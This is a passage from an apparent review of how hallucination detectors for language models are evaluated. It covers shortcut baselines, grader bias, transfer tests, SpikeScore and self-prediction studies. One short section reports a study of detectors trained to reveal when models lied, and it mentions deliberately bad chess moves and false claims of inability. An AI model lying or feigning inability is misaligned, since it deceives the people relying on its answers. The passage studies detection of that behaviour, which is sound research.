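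They compared the rule with published detectors on answers by Llama 2 7B. ReDeEP, the best of these detectors, combines measurements of how much the model's attention draws on the supplied text and how much its feed-forward layers change what the model is about to write. One version takes these measurements for single tokens and another for chunks of text. The other two detectors train a classifier on hidden states.

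| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Task-type rule | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, tokens | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, chunks | 0.746 |

The rule works because the tasks have very different error rates. Over the whole dataset, human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of this model's data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. The rates are somewhat lower in the test set. The study's precision and recall figures imply that it contains 150 answers per task, of which 123, 52 and 51 respectively are hallucinations. Because the rule flags only the data-to-text answers, it catches 123 of the 226 hallucinations and passes 197 of the 224 correct answers. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of these two shares, (0.544 + 0.879) / 2 = 0.712.

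Within each task, the rule cannot rank answers, and ReDeEP does only a little better. The table shows the AUROC of ReDeEP's token version for three answering models.

| Answering model | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All tasks | Task-type rule, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.71 or 0.73 |

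The study gives two values for the rule on Llama 3. The 0.40 for Llama 2 7B may not be meaningfully below chance, because only 27 of its data-to-text answers were correct and the standard error is about six points.

A pooled AUROC combines comparisons within tasks with comparisons between tasks. For Llama 2 7B, only 27% of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer come from the same task. ReDeEP ranks about 55% of those pairs correctly, and about 80% of the pairs that span two tasks. The one-line rule ranks 50% and 79% correctly. Nearly all of ReDeEP's success could therefore come from giving data-to-text answers higher scores.

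Detectors trained on hidden states could easily learn to do this. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's last layer to recognise the data-to-text prompts, which contain data in JSON, a format for structured data. The probe achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the test set. Any probe trained on all three tasks could therefore use this information, although the result does not show that a particular probe does.

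Hidden states seem to contain some information about errors within tasks. A linear probe trained to detect hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.80 over all tasks, 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on data-to-text and 0.64 on summaries. But these scores may also come from patterns specific to each task, and the probe was close to chance on a different dataset.

### The question alone

For factual questions, the corresponding baseline predicts errors from the question. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) call its score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They asked Llama 3 8B factual questions, graded the answers, and trained a nonlinear probe (a small neural network) to predict the grades from Llama's hidden state at the point where the answer begins.

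For the baseline, they trained the same kind of network to predict the same grades, but gave it the output of sBERT instead of Llama's hidden state. sBERT is a sentence encoder that received only the question. With 22.7 million parameters, it is too small to store many facts, so its output should mostly represent simple properties of the question, such as subject and type. The output contains no information about Llama.

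The tests used several datasets, including ParaRel, which has about 25,000 prompts on facts such as a person's field of work, and Mintaka, which has 20,000 questions written by crowd workers. They also used versions of the datasets designed to have fewer shortcuts. In one version of ParaRel, the networks trained on 15 domains and were tested on 16 others. For Mintaka, yes-or-no and numerical questions were removed, and training and testing then also used different subjects.

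| Dataset | Question-only AUROC | Probe AUROC | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 6 |
| ParaRel, domains separated | 0.576 | 0.703 | 13 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 10 |
| Mintaka, two question types removed | 0.641 | 0.757 | 12 |
| Mintaka, subjects also separated | 0.616 | 0.728 | 11 |

On the original ParaRel, the probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.888, and a small encoder with no information about Llama came within about six points. The probe's score alone therefore doesn't show that the hidden states are very informative about what Llama knows. The larger Llama 3 70B gave a similar result, with 0.860 for the question-only baseline and 0.899 for the probe.

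ParaRel is easy for the baseline because Llama gets nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others. Some of this comes from the grading. When asked which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, a model can correctly answer "mathematics", but ParaRel accepts only "physics". A predictor trained on these grades learns that answers about a person's field are usually marked wrong, even though many are right. Mintaka's questions are more specific and usually have one answer, but Llama's accuracy still varies by question type. It answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and only 40% of the numerical ones.

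Separating the domains on ParaRel lowered the baseline's score by 25 points and the probe's by 18. The probe therefore also seems to have relied heavily on differences in difficulty between domains. Its remaining lead of 13 points suggests that Llama's hidden states contain additional information, which could be uncertainty or details of the question that the small encoder doesn't capture.

Seo and colleagues also tested a confidence score that averages the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Training can adjust only the number of tokens in the average, which leaves little room to fit differences in difficulty between domains. On ParaRel with separated domains, the score's AUROC was 0.595. When they told Llama to answer in one word, it rose to 0.731, above the probe's 0.703. On the version of Mintaka with separated subjects, the same instruction raised it from 0.692 to 0.755, compared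 with 0.728 for the probe.

Their explanation is that an ordinary answer often begins by repeating words from the question, which are likely whether or not the model knows the fact. This looks like a readout gain, because the instruction changed the form of the answer but not the model's weights. The result also shows that an uncertainty signal can be useful on data where a question-only baseline is weak.

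### The problem with subtracting the baseline

Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only AUROC from the probe's AUROC and interpret the difference as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. They justify this with Shapley analysis, a method for dividing a result among the factors that produced it. On ParaRel, the difference grows from 6 to 13 points when the domains are separated. They conclude that a predictor relies more on information about the model when questions offer fewer shortcuts.

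However, AUROCs do not add up in this way. If they did, two useless predictors with AUROCs of 0.5 would add up to a perfect score of 1. A high baseline also leaves less room for improvement, so going from 0.83 to 0.89 may take more information than going from 0.58 to 0.70.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a predictor combines one score from the question with another from the model's uncertainty. For both scores, right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the two scores are independent among right answers and among wrong answers. The best combination then satisfies

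z² = z_Q² + z_M²

where each z is the value at which the standard normal distribution reaches the corresponding AUROC. Here z belongs to the combination, z_Q to the question score and z_M to the uncertainty score. On the original ParaRel, z = 1.21 and z_Q = 0.94, so z_M = 0.77, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.78 for uncertainty alone. With separated domains, z = 0.53 and z_Q = 0.19, so z_M = 0.50 and the AUROC is 0.69.

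Under these assumptions, the model's uncertainty contributes more on the original dataset, even though the simple difference is smaller there. Real scores won't follow the assumptions exactly, but the example shows that the size of the difference is not enough to determine which dataset reveals more about uncertainty.

The two sources of information may also overlap. Suppose a model knows every fact about famous people and none about obscure ones, and its internal uncertainty reflects this perfectly. An encoder that recognises obscure names would also predict the model's errors perfectly. Subtracting the encoder's score from the score for the model's uncertainty would give zero, even though that uncertainty is a perfect guide to the errors.

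The difference can also overstate Llama's awareness of its own knowledge. A small encoder may recognise that a question is about a film director but not that the director is obscure. If Llama's hidden state represents obscurity, the probe can use it to predict errors that the encoder misses. A larger encoder might remove much of the difference without any access to Llama.

Comparing answers that the baseline scores as equally risky is more informative. If a detector still ranks wrong answers above right ones among those, it must be using information that the baseline lacks. This avoids adding and subtracting AUROCs, though it still attributes any information the two share to the baseline.

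Experiments such as those of Hu and colleagues need two question-only baselines, one trained on the original model's errors and one on the tuned model's. If tuning raises both the detector's AUROC and the question-only AUROC by eight points, the detector may have improved only because the tuned model's errors are easier to predict from the question. This explanation is less likely if only the detector's AUROC rises.

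### Answer length

Detectors that score a finished answer can also use features of its form, the simplest of which is length. *The Illusion of Progress* tested three length-based scores. The table gives their AUROCs averaged over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, with five examples in the prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
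| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of length over ten samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For Mistral, the length of a single answer scored higher than perplexity and came within four points of semantic entropy, which takes far more compute. For Llama, answer length scored about ten points below both.

The other two length scores come closer to semantic entropy for Llama, but both are computed from repeated samples, so they have some access to the model's uncertainty. When a model gives a different answer on every attempt, the lengths usually vary too, so their standard deviation is a crude measure of disagreement. Even the length of one answer may reflect uncertainty. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that wrong answers are longer partly because a model adds context to keep an incorrect answer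 coherent. If models also write more when they are unsure, length provides some information about uncertainty, although a change in the prompt or the model's style could easily remove that information.

Length is a more obvious shortcut in datasets of artificial hallucinations. *HaluEval* (2023) contains 30,000 hallucinated samples that ChatGPT produced on request. *Chainpoll* (2023), which proposes its own detector, excluded the dataset from its benchmark because of this shortcut. In the question-answering part, the hallucinated answers averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers were shorter than 25 characters, but only 5% of the hallucinated ones were, so flagging every answer of 25 characters or more would give an AUROC of about 0.925.

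A detector trained on these examples can reach a high score by learning that hallucinations are long. *Chainpoll* points out that this success would not transfer to hallucinations that a model produces naturally. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a financial dataset of 15,443 answer pairs, where hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0.

Response length can also be a strong predictor of hallucination when models write freely. *HalluCXR* (2026) studied models that interpret chest X-rays, a different task from factual question answering. A logistic regression on length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, question type and case category raised it only to 0.858. Confidence therefore added little to length, though it may have been informative by itself. But on narrowly targeted questions with short answers, length had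 an AUROC of 0.449, slightly below chance.

Task tuning tends to make answers shorter and more uniform in length, so length should become less useful for detecting errors. A detector that largely tracks length could therefore get worse after tuning even if the model has lost no information about its errors.

### Graders that share a bias with the detector

Length can also predict grades because the grader misgrades long answers, as ROUGE-L often does. When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words that contains it scores 2 / (n + 1). With the usual threshold of 0.3, every answer of six or more words fails. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with "1813" as the reference. The model's 12-word answer names Jane Austen and gives the right year, but it scores 0.15 and counts as a hallucination.

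Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how grading errors affect AUROC. Suppose first that the errors are unrelated to the detector's score, among both right and wrong answers. Their result then simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (r + w − 1)

Here r is the share of answers graded right that are right, and w is the share of answers graded wrong that are wrong. If r = 0.9 and w = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71. Such grading errors move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the best detector still has the highest AUROC if r + w is greater than 1, apart from sampling noise.

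That is reassuring when comparing detectors on one set of answers, but not when comparing results before and after fine-tuning. Shorter answers can make ROUGE's grades more accurate, which alone raises the measured AUROC. The effect of adding examples to the prompt suggests how large this increase could be. Without examples, ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open as correct, while GPT-4o-mini marked 39.0% as correct. With five examples, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%. If GPT-4o-mini's grades are right and ROUGE never marked a wrong answer as correct, w rose from 0.66 to 0.81. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 in both cases would then appear to improve from 0.70 to 0.74.

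The distortion is worse when the grader and the detector share a bias. Take 500 right and 500 wrong answers, half of each long and half short, so that length says nothing about correctness. A detector that gives long answers high scores has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now let the grader mark every long answer wrong and grade the short ones correctly:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Graded right | 250 | 0 |
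| Graded wrong | 250 | 500 |

Two thirds of the answers graded wrong are long and score above every answer graded right. The other third are short and tie with the answers graded right. The detector therefore gets an AUROC of 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83, even though it has no ability to find errors. A detector that scored short answers higher would get 0.17. The shared bias therefore changes the detectors' ranking as well as their scores.

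Real data shows the same effect. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answer length had an AUROC of 0.934 on Mistral's zero-shot NQ-Open answers when ROUGE was used to grade them, higher than any of the established detectors. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, the AUROC of length was 0.634. Semantic entropy is less affected by length, but still correlated with it at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

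Santilli and colleagues found this pattern across eight uncertainty methods, seven graders, four models and four datasets. Answer length was competitive with real uncertainty methods when the grader compared words or sentence vectors, but it came last when a language model graded the answers. They also collected four human judgments on each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed best with people.

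Length did better in *The Illusion of Progress*, even with a language model as the grader. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which probably made the answers more similar in length, so length was less informative.

A language model used as a grader can share other biases with a detector. If the same model grades the answers and supplies the detector's score, it may make the same mistake in both roles, for example by accepting a plausible false answer and giving it high confidence. Santilli and colleagues expect such shared errors to inflate the detector's measured performance, though only moderately if the grader rarely errs. Unusual words may also bias word-matching graders, because they can raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

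Detectors trained on graded answers are especially vulnerable to the grader's bias, since they can learn it directly. Testing them on new answers with the same grader would then count the learned bias as accuracy. Testing with a different grader, checked against human grades, can reveal the problem.

### Random labels as a control for probes

A probe's score may also reflect its capacity to fit arbitrary labels. A linear probe on 3,072 numbers can perfectly separate almost any 2,000 training answers, even if they are marked right or wrong at random, so its AUROC on the training data is meaningless. In a random-label control, researchers train the probe the same way on random grades instead of the real ones, then test it on held-out answers, where its AUROC should be about 0.5.

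A clearly higher value points to a flaw in the procedure. For example, several answers to one question may share a random label and appear in both the training and the test set, so the probe can succeed by recognising the question. Choosing the best layer on the test set also inflates the result. With 250 right and 250 wrong test answers, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.026. The best of 28 such probes, one per layer, would score about 0.55 on average if their errors were independent, and somewhat less in practice because layers resemble each other. Hu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer on separate data.

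Training a probe on fully random labels cannot show whether it relies on a dataset pattern, because shuffling the labels destroys the pattern along with any real signal. A probe that has learned only that questions asking for a year are more likely to lead to hallucinations would pass this control.

A more useful version shuffles the grades only within each task or question type, in both the training and the test data. This preserves each group's error rate but removes any connection between a particular answer and its grade. A probe trained on the shuffled grades can learn only which groups have higher error rates. With the RAGTruth error rates for Llama 2 7B, such a probe should reach an AUROC of up to about 0.71, compared with 0.80 for the linear probe trained on the real grades. This test shows how much of a probe's score the known groups could explain, but it cannot account for unlabelled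 patterns.

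## Tests on datasets the detector was not trained on

A transfer test evaluates a detector on data from outside its training set. It can expose patterns that nobody has identified, whereas a baseline can only account for patterns that researchers think to include in it. A detector that relies on unidentified patterns should do worse on data where they are missing.

What the test reveals depends on how the new data differ from the training data:

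| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example of a pattern that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topic | Subject of the questions | Question type, task, language, answering model | Dates are wrong more often than places |
| New question type | Kind of answer, such as a year or a name | Topic, task, language, answering model | Questions about obscure people get wrong answers |
| New task | What the model has to do, such as summarising | Language, answering model | Long answers contain more errors |
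| New language | Language of the questions and answers | Topic, question type, task, answering model | Any pattern in topics or question types |
| New answering model | Model that writes the answers | Questions, task, language | Some questions are hard for most models |

Most published tests switch to another dataset, which usually changes several things at once. Moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD, for example, changes the topics, the tasks, the length of the answers and how they are graded, so a drop in AUROC could come from any of these changes.

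The experiments below test detectors trained or tuned on one dataset on other datasets. For a fine-tuned answering model, the equivalent test would be to tune it on TriviaQA, for example, and compare detection on NQ-Open before and after tuning. Hu and colleagues did not run such a test.

### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. They also trained some of the detectors on SQuAD and tested them on RAGTruth. The table shows AUROC for Llama 2 7B. The random forest is a classifier that combines many decision trees, and ReDeEP has settings that researchers tune on a dataset.

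| Detector | RAGTruth to RAGTruth | SQuAD to SQuAD | RAGTruth to SQuAD | SQuAD to RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 | 0.448 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 | 0.484 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | – | 0.552 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.516 | – |

Every detector scored close to chance on the dataset it was not trained on. With Llama 3 8B, the linear probe did little better, scoring 0.504 when trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, and 0.537 when trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth.

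However, ReDeEP's AUROC of 0.516 on SQuAD does not show a loss from transfer, because it is the same when ReDeEP is tuned on SQuAD. Dolly, another dataset of answers based on supplied text, gives clearer evidence of such a loss. With Llama 3 8B, ReDeEP scored 0.622 on Dolly with settings tuned there, but 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

Dubanowska and colleagues also tested transfer between the three tasks within RAGTruth. With Llama 2 7B, a linear probe trained on one task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the other two. But it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on its own task, so its score had little room to fall. These low scores may partly reflect the choice of layer, since the researchers used the layer that worked best for all tasks combined.

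### Why a detector can fail on new data

**The threshold may not fit a new dataset.** If right answers score around 0.3 and wrong ones around 0.7 in the training data, a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If the scores are around 0.6 and 0.9 on a new dataset, the same threshold flags almost every answer. The detector still ranks wrong answers above right ones, so a threshold of 0.75 would separate them.

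*SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for locating hallucinations within answers, found that a detector fine-tuned on RAGTruth, where most answers have low hallucination rates, predicted too few hallucinations on datasets with higher rates. Another detector, fine-tuned on the question-answering set PsiloQA, predicted too many on datasets with low rates.

A change in the threshold should not affect AUROC if researchers compute it from the detector's continuous scores. If they use its yes-or-no predictions instead, AUROC is the average of two numbers, the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers passed, as for the task-type rule. A detector that flags everything then gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, even if its continuous scores rank the answers perfectly.

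This may have happened with the linear probe. In most of the tables by Dubanowska and colleagues, its AUROC almost exactly equals its recall averaged over right and wrong answers, as it would if computed from yes-or-no predictions. The probe's 0.514 on SQuAD could therefore be partly a threshold problem. SAPLMA's failure is harder to explain this way. It flagged nearly every SQuAD answer, so yes-or-no predictions would give an AUROC of about 0.50. Its reported 0.552 thus seems to come from continuous scores that ranked the answers poorly.

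**The two datasets may define hallucination differently.** In RAGTruth, human annotators mark any part of an answer that the source does not support, such as a mention of free WiFi in a long description of a restaurant that has none according to the data. For SQuAD, a language model compares a short answer with a reference answer. A detector that has learned to find small unsupported details may be of little use on SQuAD.

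Suppose that 300 of 1,000 answers contain an unsupported detail and 200 give the wrong main answer, including 100 that do both. A detector that flags exactly the answers with unsupported details will flag 100 of the 200 wrong main answers and pass 600 of the 800 right ones. On the same answers, its AUROC is 1 for unsupported details but (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625 for wrong main answers.

Labels can differ even between studies that use the same dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used labels for a fixed set of RAGTruth answers and found that no method scored above 0.57. In *OpenHalDet*, each model writes its own answers to the RAGTruth prompts and GPT-4o-mini grades them. SAPLMA scored 0.780 there with Llama 3.1 8B. A transfer test is easier to interpret if one grader applies the same definition to both datasets.

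**The detector may have learned a dataset pattern.** In RAGTruth, the obvious candidate is that error rates differ between tasks, which has no counterpart in SQuAD. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a linear probe trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, the one most like SQuAD, scored just 0.509 on SQuAD.

The probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.686 on it, so the hidden states contain something that predicts errors on that dataset. This may be real uncertainty that the RAGTruth probe did not detect, or a pattern specific to SQuAD.

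Changing the wording is a cleaner test because it can keep the definition of an error the same. Dubanowska and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance on negated statements. SAPLMA seemed to have learned something like "true and contains no negation". Different definitions of truth cannot explain this failure, but a poorly placed threshold may have contributed to it, since accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold.

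Fine-tuned detectors have failed similarly at lie detection, a different task. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than prompting a model without this training. Including more types of lie in the training data did not help.

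Transfer worked best between lies that looked alike. For example, a detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability also recognised deliberately bad chess moves. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned these surface similarities, but also consider that a model may have no access to the reasons for its own answer. Noisy labels are another possible cause of the uneven transfer, since a review changed about a quarter of them. These results are only indirect evidence about hallucination detectors, because a lie contradicts what the model otherwise states as its belief, whereas a hallucination can be an honest error.

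### Trained probes against untrained scores

In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on each of six datasets separately and tested them on the other five. The datasets cover trivia (TriviaQA), common sense (CommonsenseQA), reading comprehension (Belebele), conversations about a passage (CoQA) and two kinds of mathematics problem (Math and SVAMP).

The main results of *OpenHalDet* show how the same detectors perform without a shift between training and test data. The benchmark covers 17 datasets but splits each one into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, so it does not test transfer between datasets. The table compares the two studies for Llama 3.1 8B. PRISM uses a prompt to shape the hidden states before classifying them, and ICR Probe tracks how the hidden states change from layer to layer.

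| Detector | Trained to predict | Same dataset, *OpenHalDet* (average of question-answering sets) | New datasets, Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 0.760 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | – | 0.625 | 0.670 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Semantic entropy | 0.810 | 0.528 |
| SAPLMA | Correctness | 0.810 | 0.576 |
| PRISM | Correctness | 0.820 | 0.703 |
| ICR Probe | Correctness | 0.607 | 0.744 |

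With Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA beat semantic entropy by more than 18 points when the training and test data came from the same dataset. On new datasets, it was nine points worse, and even perplexity did better. A developer who chose between these three methods by their same-dataset scores would therefore have picked the worst one for new datasets. PRISM, however, had the best same-dataset score and still came second on new datasets. Semantic entropy and perplexity also beat SAPLMA on new datasets for the three other models that Deng and colleagues tested.

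The size of the drop is less certain because the two studies use different test data and settings. Perplexity scores 12 points lower in the second column, even though it needs no training. ICR Probe scores higher on new datasets than on the ones it trained on in *OpenHalDet*, which transfer would not explain. Comparisons within each column avoid this problem.

Semantic entropy probes were designed to avoid depending on one dataset's correctness grades. Like correctness probes, they read the model's hidden states, but they learn to predict whether its sampled answers disagree in meaning, so their training data need no reference answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes*, which introduced the method, reports that they generalise better than correctness probes.

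In Deng and colleagues' results, by contrast, the semantic entropy probe scored four to five points below SAPLMA for all four models. Both scored so close to chance that their order matters little, but removing the grades from the training labels was evidently not enough to make the probe work on these datasets.

The same-dataset results suggest one reason. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored more than 18 points higher than the semantic entropy it was trained to predict. *OpenHalDet* estimates semantic entropy from only five samples, so a probe can outperform its target by averaging out the noise in those estimates. But the probe may also have learned which questions in a dataset tend to produce disagreement among the sampled answers, which would help much less on other datasets. The lead varied by model, and with Llama 3.2 3B the two scored almost the same.

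### SpikeScore

Deng and colleagues propose a detector that uses the same probes but works much better on new data. After the model answers a question, a script continues the conversation with follow-up prompts until there are 20 answers. SAPLMA scores each of them, giving a sequence s₁, s₂, …, s₂₀. SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in this sequence:

SpikeScore = max_k |s_{k+1} − 2s_k + s_{k−1}|

The idea is that a model contradicts itself more in a conversation that starts from a wrong answer, which makes the probe's scores fluctuate. The average SpikeScore was more than twice as high for hallucinated answers as for correct ones.

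The formula also removes some dataset patterns, which probably helps explain the better transfer. Suppose a probe adds 0.3 to the score of every answer about a year. In a conversation that starts from a correct year, three successive scores might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. In another that starts from a wrong country, they might be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2. The first scores alone would rank the correct year as riskier than the wrong country. But the bends, |0.5 − 1.2 + 0.5| = 0.2 and |0.2 − 1.4 + 0.2| = 1.0, rank them correctly. The extra 0.3 cancels because it is the same in all three scores.

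For Llama 3.1 8B, SpikeScore had an average AUROC of 0.786 on new datasets, compared with 0.576 for SAPLMA alone. The results depended on the training set:

| Training set (tested on the other five) | SAPLMA | SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.614 | 0.765 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.522 | 0.745 |
| Belebele | 0.507 | 0.772 |
| CoQA | 0.636 | 0.858 |
| Math | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| SVAMP | 0.579 | 0.775 |

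Part of the gain needs no training on graded answers. When Deng and colleagues replaced SAPLMA with perplexity in the formula, AUROC was 0.716, compared with 0.643 for perplexity alone. The follow-up answers therefore contain useful information, and using SAPLMA, the trained probe, instead of perplexity adds another seven points.

SpikeScore also worked when the models answered from retrieved passages. After training on CoQA, it scored 0.795 on TriviaQA and 0.815 on RAGTruth with Llama 3.1 8B, while SAPLMA scored about 0.60 on both.

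However, the comparison with SAPLMA may exaggerate the difference. Deng and colleagues describe the test data as an even mixture of five datasets but report the mean AUROC across datasets, treating it as equivalent to AUROC on the mixture. The two measures differ because AUROC on a mixture also compares answers from different datasets. If the researchers used the mixture, SAPLMA's AUROC would be lower whenever its scores were generally higher on one dataset than another, and SpikeScore would largely avoid that loss.

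Their theoretical guarantee also rests on assumptions that do not hold in every test. From the averages and spreads they observed with Llama 3.1 8B, they calculate that a hallucinated answer should have a higher SpikeScore than a correct one at least 77.5% of the time. Apart from ties, this probability is the AUROC, and three of the six AUROCs measured for that model are lower.

### Uncertainty heads and ensembles

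Another way to improve transfer is to give the detector fewer details about the question. MBZUAI's article *Truth from uncertainty* (2025) describes "uncertainty heads", small networks that use a model's attention and its scores for possible next tokens to estimate whether each claim in an answer is a hallucination. Artem Shelmanov, who led the work, says detectors based on hidden states tend to memorise which topics the model handles well.

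The researchers trained the heads only on English text, but the heads still outperformed other systems by 13% in German, 10% in Chinese and 9% in Russian. They also beat other trained detectors on every new topic except landmarks, where they were slightly behind the best competitor. In the original setting, they led the next-best system by 5%.

These percentages are the heads' leads over other systems, not AUROC values, so they do not measure how much performance the heads lost when the language changed. The heads' lead could grow in German because the other systems got much worse. Even so, the results are evidence that not all trained detectors fail outside their training data.

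Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, removed the internal features altogether. Their ensembles are classifiers that combine existing uncertainty scores. For short answers, they combine 17 scores, including sequence probability, semantic entropy and verbalized confidence. The researchers trained the ensembles on graded answers from two Gemini and two GPT models.

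They tested transfer between paired datasets:

| Kind of data | Training and test sets |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | OpenR1-Math and BigMath, in both directions |
| Factual questions | HotpotQA and SimpleQA, in both directions |
| Programming | Programs that read and write text to programs written as functions |
| Long answers | World's largest rivers and edible mushrooms, in both directions |

With four models, this makes 28 tests. In 13 of them, an ensemble trained on the other dataset did as well as one trained on the test dataset. The largest loss was 0.03 AUROC. The transferred ensemble beat the best single uncertainty score in 23 tests, tied in two and lost in three. The losses were small:

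| Model | Training set | Test set | Transferred ensemble | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenR1-Math | BigMath | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text-based programs | Function-based programs | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single score using the test data, which a developer could not do. This makes it harder for the ensembles to do better than the single score. But they also report the best of four ways to combine the scores in each test, which may favour the ensembles.

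The contrast with SAPLMA is large, but the two experiments differ in two ways. An ensemble takes only 17 numbers as input, all meant to measure uncertainty, while a probe on hidden states takes thousands that also describe the topic and the type of question. This gives the probe many more opportunities to learn a shortcut. The ensembles were also tested on easier shifts, from one set of mathematics problems to another, while SAPLMA was tested on a shift from mathematics to trivia. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between such different domains or between answering models, and they warn that the losses there may be much larger.

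### When both datasets share a pattern

A detector can also succeed on new data because the same shortcut works there. In the earlier example of a dataset with year and country questions, a detector that recognised only the question type had an AUROC of 0.71. It would have the same AUROC on any new dataset with the same mix of question types and the same error rate for each type, even if every topic were new.

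Even in the most successful transfer tests, the detectors may have relied on patterns that the training and test datasets share. The rivers and mushrooms datasets use the same question template, so a claim about a number may be risky in both. A detector trained on English biographies could learn that dates of birth are often wrong and apply this to German biographies of other people. These examples don't show that the detectors did this, but their AUROC alone cannot rule it out.

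Researchers can check for patterns shared between datasets by training a question-only baseline and a length baseline on the original dataset, then testing both on the new one alongside the detector. If the question-only baseline drops from 0.70 to 0.50 while the detector stays at 0.75, the question patterns that baseline learned cannot explain the detector's success. If both scores stay above 0.70, the new dataset is too similar to the old one to show whether the detector relies on those patterns.

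A better test set reverses the suspected pattern. When the error rates for years and countries are swapped, the detector that uses only question types falls to 0.29, while one that tracks the model's uncertainty about each answer should still rank most answers correctly. However, researchers must know which pattern to reverse, and some patterns, such as the difficulty of questions about obscure people, are hard to reverse.

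## Tests of whether the signal comes from the model's own knowledge

A transfer test cannot rule out that a detector only recognises hard questions. Three other designs test more directly whether the signal comes from the answering model. Researchers can try to predict the answering model's errors with a different model, change its knowledge while keeping the question the same, or compare several of its answers to one question.

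### Predicting one model's errors with another model

If a detector draws on a model's internal uncertainty, that model should predict its own errors better than other models can, because they have no access to its internal state. Researchers call this advantage privileged access. To test for it, they train model A on its own graded answers, train model B on the same answers and grades, and compare how well the two predict A's errors on new questions. If B does as well as A, both may have learned to predict errors from the text and grades alone.

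Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave the design its current form in *Looking Inward*, though their models predicted behaviour instead of correctness. They trained models on 30,000 examples to answer hypothetical questions about a model's response to a prompt, such as what the response's second character would be. The table shows the share of correct predictions on new tasks.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Llama 3.1 70B as predictor | GPT-4o as predictor |
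|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behavior levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the advantage disappeared on some tasks. In predicting whether Llama would give in to pressure from a user, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

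These results may not carry over to predicting correctness. A model could work out its answer internally and report the second character, but whether the answer is right depends on facts outside the model. Even for behaviour, later evidence is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own and each other's behaviour, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from models of other families that gave the same answers.

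Kadavath and colleagues ran a version of the test on correctness in 2022. They took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pre-training data, and trained each to predict both models' success on TriviaQA from the question alone.

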